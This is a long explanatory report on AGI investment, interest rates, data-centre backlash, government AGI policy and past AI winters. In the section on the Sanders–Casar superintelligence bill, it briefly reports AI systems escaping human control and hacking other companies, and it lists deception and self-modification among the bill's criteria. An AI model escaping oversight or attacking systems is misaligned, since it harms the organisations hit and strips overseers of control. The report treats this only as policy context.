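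Morgan Stanley estimated that data centres would cost $2.9 trillion up to 2028 and that the hyperscalers' own cash would cover half, Milmo reports. The rest has to come from sources such as bonds and private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Meta borrowed $29 billion that way for its Louisiana site. JP Morgan calculated that AI-related companies accounted for about 15% of investment-grade debt in the United States, more than the banking sector. In October 2025, before the four companies' capital spending nearly doubled, the Bank of England warned of a possible "sharp correction" in share prices, and the International Monetary Fund thought valuations were heading towards those of the dot-com bubble.

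### What interest rates suggest about AGI

If investors expected AGI to transform the economy soon, the effects should show up well beyond technology shares. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) looks for them in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that market prices already reflect what investors know.) People have little reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect AI to have killed them by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

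Economists summarise the idea in the Ramsey rule:

Real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption

Impatience here includes the yearly chance that nobody will be alive to spend the savings. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add roughly one point to real interest rates, which means γ is about one. By that rule, if investors were confident of 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%. He prefers real rates to share prices as a test because AGI could push shares either way. It might raise profits, but higher interest rates make future profits worth less today, and competition between AI companies could keep profits low.

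Chow and his co-authors concluded from the low long-term real interest rates in 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong.

Real interest rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, according to Roytburg. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). In November, the economist Robin Brooks noted that long-term real yields were at their highest in more than two decades (EconoTimes, 2026, *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession*). By Halperin's rule, the rise since 2021 could mean that investors expect growth to speed up by as much, but there are several other explanations.

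One explanation for the rise in interest rates is that they started from an unusual low during the pandemic, and then the Federal Reserve raised them to fight inflation. Halperin says this is probably the main reason in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Brooks blames government deficits, hawkish Federal Reserve officials and the effect of oil prices on expected inflation. Data centres may also push rates up, since their builders compete with other borrowers for loans. Halperin partly attributes the rise to hyperscalers' capital spending, now about 2% of US economic output a year. This spending can raise rates even if nobody in the bond market believes in AGI. The effect has been modest so far because investment in housing has fallen as investment in data centres has grown, and total private investment has stayed roughly flat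 as a share of the economy since 2018, according to Horwich's article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested competing explanations for the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The rate has risen about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three-day windows around AI news, budget news and Federal Reserve meetings. The rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around AI news, whereas it should have risen if hopes for AI had driven the increase. Budget news accounted for about 20% of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. They call the result a puzzle, and warn that the period is short and that they may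 have misclassified some events.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around the average release and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to predict an earlier date for AGI. So investors appear to react to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one Halperin's argument implies.

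In the simplest model, the falls mean that an average release lowered either expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points. Halperin told Roytburg that the pattern would suggest investors had been disappointed on average. But the biggest falls came with the most encouraging releases, which does not fit that explanation well.

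In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate drops to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Other households expect to consume less and keep buying safe bonds, which holds rates down even in a boom. If Maresca is right, a low real rate is poor evidence that investors doubt AGI. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot decide between such explanations with their data.

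Halperin's conclusion is now less stark than the 2023 essay's. For the next five years he expects something like "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", but not yet the singularity. He said in March that the test can rule out confident expectations of 10% or 30% growth, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. He also thought AI companies could make a lot of money without explosive economic growth. This fits the break-even calculation, which depends on cloud sales and how long servers last and doesn't require 10% growth. The bond market's apparent doubts about AGI are a problem mainly for investors whose plans depend on it.

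### Shareholders and lenders

Shareholders lose first if the spending disappoints, and they can lose quickly, as they did in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, the day after its results. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports a 4.4% fall in the broader S&P 500. Investors had become less sure how many data centres Americans would allow, and some were already worried about debt, though nothing had happened to the chips or the customers that week.

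Losses would also reach people who never chose to bet on AI. Seven technology companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500, so most pension funds own them. The richest 10% of US households hold almost 90% of the country's shares and mutual funds, but their spending supports other people's jobs. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that people spend about three cents a year out of each extra dollar of stock wealth. If they cut spending at the same rate when stocks fall, a lasting loss of $2 trillion would reduce spending by about $60 billion a year.

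Lenders lose money once a borrower's losses have wiped out its shareholders. This is unlikely at Microsoft or Alphabet, which make large profits from other businesses, but more likely at "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent them out. Both companies lost at least half their market value after October 6, and the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to a record. A neocloud whose main customer leaves still has to repay its loans, and its collateral consists largely of chips that lose value every year.

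Guarantees can shift these losses to others, but they don't remove them. Nvidia's reported $105 billion guarantee on OpenAI's Ohio lease, for example, protects the project's lenders by putting Nvidia's shareholders at risk. But OpenAI would be most likely to abandon the site in a slump, when nobody else wanted computing power and Nvidia's sales were falling, so the guarantee could be weakest when the lenders most needed it. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Milmo that if AGI fails to arrive on time, trouble could spread through several debt markets at once, because the builders are borrowing in all of them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, agrees that a stall in progress could cause a crash, although he thinks a stall is unlikely.

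### Utility customers and taxpayers

Shareholders and lenders at least stand to gain if things go well. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that earlier technology booms had rewarded a few people while society as a whole bore the risks. Some of the article's claims have not held up, including its claim that making AI models larger no longer brought worthwhile gains, but who bears the risk doesn't depend on how good the models are.

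Electricity bills are the most direct way for a loss to reach people who never invested. A utility that builds a power plant for a data centre usually recovers the cost from its customers over decades. If the data centre closes early or never opens, the remaining customers may have to pay for the plant. Louisiana took on this kind of risk in August 2025, when its Public Service Commission approved three gas-fired plants that the utility Entergy planned mainly for Meta's Hyperion site. Meta's contract was for 15 years, while gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. There may be no loss if Meta renews or other industries want the power. Otherwise, Entergy's other customers could be left paying for plants that are no longer needed.

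Forecasts of AI demand can also raise household electricity bills before the data centres are built. PJM, which runs the power grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when needed. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated in 2025 that existing and forecast data centre demand had added $9.3 billion to the cost of a single auction. Utilities pass such costs on to their customers.

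Virginia has more data centres than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's auditors, found that electricity rates at the time divided costs fairly between data centres and other customers. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation.

The same auditors put the value of Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. The exemption exposes taxpayers differently from a power plant. The state gives up little if a company never builds, but if the company builds and then fails, the state has already forgone the tax on the equipment, and the local government loses property tax it may have been counting on. Even a successful site needs new servers every few years, and each round of purchases can qualify for the exemption.

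A public guarantee would expose taxpayers more directly, and OpenAI came close to asking for one. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips. She withdrew the word within hours, and Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But a few days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A credit isn't a guarantee, but taxpayers would still help pay for them without getting a share of any profit.

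### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mentioned utility bills, water use and air pollution. These places were not a random sample of the country, since a measure usually gets onto the ballot where people are already angry. But the Democrats, who had campaigned for curbs on construction, also won both houses of Congress that day.

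Analysts disagree about how much construction the backlash will stop. UBS estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres to disappear, and said up to 20% could face a much longer wait for approval. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Ives now expects capex growth to peak in 2027, a year or two earlier than he had thought. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said every hyperscaler was considering building outside the United States.

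Building fewer data centres would hurt some companies in the industry but could help others. A developer with land, pending permits and chips on order could lose a great deal if a town rejects the project. The owner of an operating data centre would face less competition and could probably charge more, which would make the break-even figure easier to reach. Residents elsewhere might end up with the rejected project and its demand for power.

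OpenAI responded on November 5 by repeating its January promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centres need, and by offering "financial assurances" to protect other grid users if it cancels or delays a project (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). It also promised to cut its power use when demand is high, publish construction plans and noise projections in advance, and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had made a similar promise about electricity costs in February, and Google made one on the same day as OpenAI for a $17 billion site in Wyoming.

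These promises address the right problem, since a cancelled project could leave other customers paying for unused power lines. How well they protect those customers depends on how large the assurances are and whether anyone can collect them from a company in financial trouble. A voluntary promise also lasts only as long as the company that makes it. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument, because it asked lawmakers to require all data centre developers to cover their own electricity costs.

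## How did AGI enter government policy?

AGI figures in government policy in three ways. Some policies name AGI or superintelligence in their text, so an official or a court may have to decide whether a system qualifies. Others concern chips, electricity or planning permission, and politicians mention AGI only in speeches justifying them. The rest apply to existing systems and depend on something measurable. For example, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 calculations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

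### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The most ambitious American proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

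The recommendation defines AGI using two different thresholds. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. A system that only equalled people would meet the first threshold but not the second, so a programme manager could not tell from this definition when the project had succeeded.

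According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner's manifesto brought the idea into the mainstream in June 2024. The commission's report followed five months later, but that doesn't prove the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner. The best evidence of how it reached them is an interview that one of them, Michael Kuiken, gave to Axios (2025). He recalled telling his colleagues "when I put this idea on the table" that they should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead.

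All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. On the day it came out, another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military. Transformer noted that he was also a close friend of Sam Altman and that the Manhattan Project language echoed some of OpenAI's own. The friendship does not show that OpenAI was involved in the recommendation, and Kuiken's account suggests that the proposal came from Kuiken himself.

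The report gave Congress little explanation of its AGI recommendation. The commission held six hearings that year and heard from 59 experts, yet its report of almost 800 pages hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation. Dean Ball, who later worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, complained in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the short recommendation was itself the most detailed account of the policy. He thought the policy came close to "government command-and-control powers" over whatever resources the race required, and that it might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

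Others took up the proposal. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, addressed a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), that called for "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such advice is not binding, and no such programme followed. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions in Aschenbrenner's manifesto against events up to May 2026. By then, the companies had not merged their efforts, Congress had not supplied trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, for the project Aschenbrenner had proposed.

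### What Washington adopted instead

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, alongside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Stargate was a private project, although the setting makes it easy to mistake for a government programme. The $500 billion was supposed to come from the companies and their lenders, and OpenAI's announcement, rather than Trump's, named AGI as a goal. Trump endorsed the project and promised to use emergency powers to help the builders get electricity.

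The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and proposes faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems and more testing of advanced models for national security risks. None of these measures depends on AGI being near. The plan sets out instructions and intentions for the executive branch, and only some of it can take effect without new rules or new money from Congress.

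AGI entered American law in a much more modest form than the commission wanted. On December 18, 2025, the annual defence policy act created an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" to plan for AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an unofficial copy of the provision, lists the committee's duties. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and work out how commanders could override an AI system.

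The deputy secretary of defense and the country's second-ranking military officer lead the committee jointly, and most of the services' deputy chiefs sit on it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part. The section expires at the end of that year. It authorises no construction and doesn't define AGI, as Lawfare pointed out. The missing definition does little harm in a planning committee, because members can study several possible meanings and their choice doesn't affect anyone's money or liberty.

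The provision's history is easier to trace than the motives behind it. On July 31, 2025, senators introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 2604*, 2025). Congress Docket's summary of the bill gives the same deadline of April 1, 2026, and the same two co-chairs as the final act. These shared details are much better evidence of a connection than closeness in time. In the compromise text that House and Senate negotiators agreed on in December, AGI was no longer in the committee's name but was still part of its duties (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). The provision has no comparable textual link to the Manhattan Project proposal, in which the commission asked for contracts and priority ratings and never mentioned a committee.

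Section 1533 of the same act covers AI that the Pentagon already buys. It requires a team to set standards for models' performance, testing and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The advocacy group ARI takes some credit for keeping that section in the final bill. Testing current systems would be useful even if the committee planning for future ones concluded that AGI was unrealistic.

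### "Super intelligence" and a bill to ban it

On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI would now be called "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". A few days earlier, he had asked his social media followers to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He told the assembly that American documents would use the new name (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The leaders who spoke after him continued to say "artificial intelligence".

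Trump's policy was to refuse international control of AI, which he rejected as a "globalist scheme". He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes him making the race argument that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He said "we have to be careful", but compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who warn about global warming.

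The speech stated a position and changed no law. Its vocabulary could still cause trouble, because Trump used a word for AI far beyond human ability to describe everything from chatbots to future systems. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such inflated language leads lawmakers to regulate imaginary minds and neglect existing software. The term "artificial intelligence" has a promotional history too. Sinha recalls that John McCarthy chose it largely to set his project apart from a rival field, in a 1955 proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop.

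The day after Trump adopted the term "super intelligence", Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI. They had announced their plan on September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

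With penalties like these, the definition of superintelligence matters, and the sponsors' own descriptions of it differ. On September 3, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described systems that "surpass human intelligence". But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI that only matches human performance is closer to AGI, so the bill would ban AGI too.

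That definition might cover products already on sale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI has existed since 2023, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said it had arrived two weeks before the bill appeared. If a court agreed with either of them, the new department's duty to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence" could apply to software that many people use at work. The sponsors surely don't intend this, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

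Other parts of the bill are easier to apply because they refer to particular abilities. For example, a system would count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as being able to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Evaluators already test for some of these, but it is hard to say how much deception should make a model illegal.

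Sanders and Casar also cited past events. Their announcement mentioned AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped human control and hacked other companies, as well as the three companies' earlier promises to stop or pause if safety fell behind. These events are a stronger basis for legislation than a forecast. By themselves, though, they support rules on testing and containment, not a permanent ban, which still depends on the sponsors' view of what future systems would do.

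The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Some AI safety campaigners also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary.

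Concern about superintelligence extends beyond progressives. A year earlier, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have the Department of Energy run a programme to evaluate advanced AI. It too covers systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which lists no progress since the bill went to committee on September 29, 2025. Sanders had also tried a less direct approach. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with experts' warnings of catastrophe but would stop the construction of new data centres, a ban that inspectors could enforce without a definition of intelligence.

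### Von der Leyen's forecast

The best-documented case in Europe began on May 20, 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke at a conference on the EU's next long-term budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this "already next year". She was arguing for a flexible budget, because nobody could know where technology would be by the end of its seven years.

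She gave no source, and people asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. It provided mostly public statements by the heads of American technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Huang. In November 2025 a group of scientists published an open letter asking her to retract the forecast. They objected that these men profit from such predictions and that the Commission had treated marketing as scientific evidence.

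The scientists were right about the evidence. The Commission has its own research centre and could have asked independent experts for a range of estimates, with reasons. Instead, the EU's most senior official lent authority to executives' predictions, and listeners had no way of knowing where the predictions came from. Anyone who then cited the Commission as confirmation would have been repeating the companies' own claims.

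Von der Leyen predicted that AI would "approach human reasoning" in 2026. That phrase is vague enough, and AI improved enough that year, that her defenders can reasonably say she was right. Her critics can point to the everyday tasks that AI systems still fail. Even if the forecast was roughly correct, she had poor grounds for it at the time, and a government that relies on such forecasts will sometimes plan for the wrong future.

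It is harder to find a decision that resulted from the remark. The EU's largest computing programme predates the speech, which was in May 2025. Von der Leyen announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories" in February, and in April the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan described up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, alongside at least 13 smaller "AI factories" built around public supercomputers. In July the Commission proposed a long-term budget of almost €2 trillion, with more flexibility than the last one, but it had other reasons for wanting flexibility, including a pandemic and a war that it had not foreseen in the previous budget. The executives' predictions may have influenced the gigafactories as well, but the documents that came to light concern the speech.

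The computing plans set targets in chips and euros, so it will be clear whether a site with 100,000 chips has been built. European companies and universities could use such a site for today's models. Expectations about AGI mainly affect the scale of these plans. A government that expects human-level AI within a year or two has more reason to want five enormous sites than a government that expects gradual improvement.

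### Britain and China

Britain's infrastructure policy is also mostly about present technology. In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, promising to expand publicly controlled computing power at least twentyfold by 2030. The plan also created AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions and help with power connections. Ministers presented the plan as a way to raise productivity and improve public services.

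Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, has since made the risk of losing control of AI central to his message. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published in November 2026, he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point after which it could improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use.

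The compact is a proposal for other governments to negotiate. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, but he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). His warning rests on a forecast, but much of what he asks for does not, since a company can report an incident or accept an outside inspection this year. "Always keep control" is harder to turn into a rule, because someone has to decide how much an AI system may do before its owner checks on it.

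Many American policies depend on what China wants. China's 2017 national plan aims for world-leading AI by 2030, with a core industry worth one trillion yuan. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to put AI to use in industry, science, public services and daily life. The policy aims to have AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 70% of the economy's relevant areas by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Officials can measure progress towards such goals, at least roughly, and can meet them with systems far short of AGI.

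In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Some Chinese companies are more explicit, including DeepSeek, whose stated goal is AGI. The public record therefore supports the claim that Chinese firms want AGI, and that the state wants to lead in AI and spread it through the economy. It doesn't establish that Beijing has a crash programme of the kind the American commission proposed, though it can't rule out a secret one.

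| Policy | Where AGI or superintelligence comes in | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| US commission's "Manhattan Project" (2024) | In the text, with two thresholds | Advice to Congress |
| Stargate (2025) | In the companies' announcement | Private investment |
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Not needed for its main measures | Executive plan |
| US defence act, section 1535 (2025) | In the text, undefined | Law until the end of 2027 |
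| US defence act, section 1533 (2025) | Not needed, as it covers models the Pentagon uses | Law |
| Trump's "super intelligence" (2026) | In a speech, as a name for all AI | Statement of intent |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | In the text, including AI that only matches people | Proposed bill |
| EU gigafactories (2025) | Not needed, as the targets are chips and money | Commission plan |
| UK computing and Growth Zones (2025) | Not needed | Government plan |
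| Manchester Compact (2026) | In a speech, as AI that improves itself | Proposal for negotiation |
| China's "AI Plus" (2025) | Not needed, as the targets are rates of use | State Council policy |

### One forecast, opposite policies

Kuiken, Trump and Sanders would all agree that AI may soon be far more powerful than it is today. Kuiken concludes that the government should fund the effort to build such AI first, Trump that it should not interfere, and Sanders that it should ban the attempt. They disagree because each combines the forecast with different assumptions, which deserve at least as much scrutiny as the forecast.

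The race argument adds the most assumptions: that the first country to get AGI will gain a large and lasting advantage, that China might be first, that government action can change the result, and that the winner will be able to control what it has built. The original Manhattan Project is an uncertain guide to the first assumption. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own four years later. Supporters reply that AGI could be different because an AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one, but nobody has shown that it would.

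Kuiken's argument that China might reach AGI first is hard to test. In May 2025 he said of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025). Military planners often assume the worst about a rival, and DeepSeek's progress that January surprised many Americans. But under his assumption, evidence of Chinese progress supports a race, and so does a lack of evidence, because the best work is presumed to be hidden. A policy based on this assumption would need some other limit on spending.

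An article in Lawfare questions whether a government project would help. A secret, centralised programme could feed public suspicion of AI, much as the association with weapons damaged trust in nuclear power, and it could intensify a contest that the United States might not win. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, argues that neither the United States nor China would stay in control of AGI if it won. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called an AGI race "a suicide race". When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control, he answered in terms of which government should own AGI, saying that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way.

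The growth argument requires both the forecast and some confidence that the benefits will arrive without much government supervision and that rules would delay them. Trump drew a comparison with the industrial revolution at the UN, but didn't estimate how much a given rule would reduce growth. The comparison can also support regulation, because industrialising countries later passed laws on factory safety, child labour and pollution, and kept growing.

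Those who fear catastrophe have to show that people could not control such a system and that a ban would hold. On the day of Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for more safeguards, backed by a new scientific report. According to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026), the report warned of a slight but real potential for irreversible harm. Such a risk can justify considerable caution, but Sanders and Casar treat it as much more than slight by proposing a permanent ban. They also have to answer the race argument, since an American ban would not bind China. Casar acknowledged that critics, some of them in the technology industry, had raised this objection to a mandatory pause. To address it, the bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements.

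People can hold several of these views at once. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk on defence policy, Mark Beall describes a race with China for economic and military supremacy, and also says that AGI "will either serve humanity or subjugate us".

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks such flexibility should make people suspicious. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he compares talk of AGI to a logical contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. He finds that Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and others promise both order and chaos from AI in a book they wrote together. He also points out that visions of paradise and apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies, and that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese victory.

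The incentives are real, but the comparison with a contradiction doesn't quite fit. Kuiken and Tegmark reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether anyone could control AGI, and researchers can gather evidence on that. Lindsay's position also depends on a forecast. He defines AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every area, and puts the chance of it arriving by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He argues that machines cannot exercise judgment because they don't care about anything. Governments would be taking a risk if they relied on this philosophical claim, especially since systems much less capable than AGI can already break into computers.

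People can support an agreement with China from several of these positions. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for one on "basic inspections and safety standards" when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Steinhauser wanted an enforceable deal to end the "reckless competition". People who fear catastrophe would want inspections in any case, and those who fear losing the race could accept them if they slowed China too. However, inspectors would need specific criteria, which the terms "AGI" and "super intelligence" don't provide.

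## What happened when governments backed earlier technological promises?

In the 1980s, Japan and the United States together spent about $1.4 billion on computers that were supposed to reason. Governments later funded nanotechnology and the human genome, and loosened the rules for companies laying fibre-optic cable. In each case the results fell short of the promises for years, but some of the spending produced things people still use.

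### What is an AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when funders lose faith in AI and cut spending on it, usually after researchers have promised too much. The usual history includes two AI winters, one in the mid-1970s and one in the early 1990s. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) checked that history against documents from earlier periods of hype and interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain.

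The Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field, and his 1973 report set off the first AI winter in Britain. He found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". As a program takes in more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones.

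The leading research group at Edinburgh largely broke up, and several British researchers left for the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, also eventually moved to North America and kept working on neural networks, which were unfashionable then but are the basis of today's AI. Lighthill was right about what AI had achieved by 1973, but those achievements were a poor guide to which research would matter later.

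Galanos thinks the "AI winter" metaphor is misleading. It implies that downturns return like seasons, but each had its own causes. At Edinburgh, rivalry among the AI researchers helped bring about Lighthill's review, and a retired researcher who had been a visiting fellow there said Lighthill made clever use of the rivalry. The metaphor also implies that AI is one technology, although some branches grew while others shrank. Machine translation lost American support in the mid-1960s, yet more than 600 people came to the first big international AI conference in 1969. One interviewee who took a master's degree in AI in the middle of the second winter didn't notice a downturn.

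### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. The next was supposed to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, with many processors working in parallel, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*. (ICOT was the institute that ran the work for Japan's trade ministry.)

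The announcement alarmed Americans, who had already lost much of the market for cars and home electronics to Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote a bestselling book about the threat, and Feigenbaum told Congress that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". The book conceded that Japan was unlikely to succeed completely within ten years, but warned that even partial success could let it dominate the market. Feigenbaum stood to benefit from the American response, since he worked in the field it would fund and was asking for a national computing centre.

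The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, was already planning its own programme. Its director, Robert Cooper, doubted that the Fifth Generation would hurt American companies as badly as Japanese cars and stereos had, because much of the project concerned the Japanese language. But the rivalry was useful for getting money from Congress. *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) calls the result a global arms race that lasted more than a decade.

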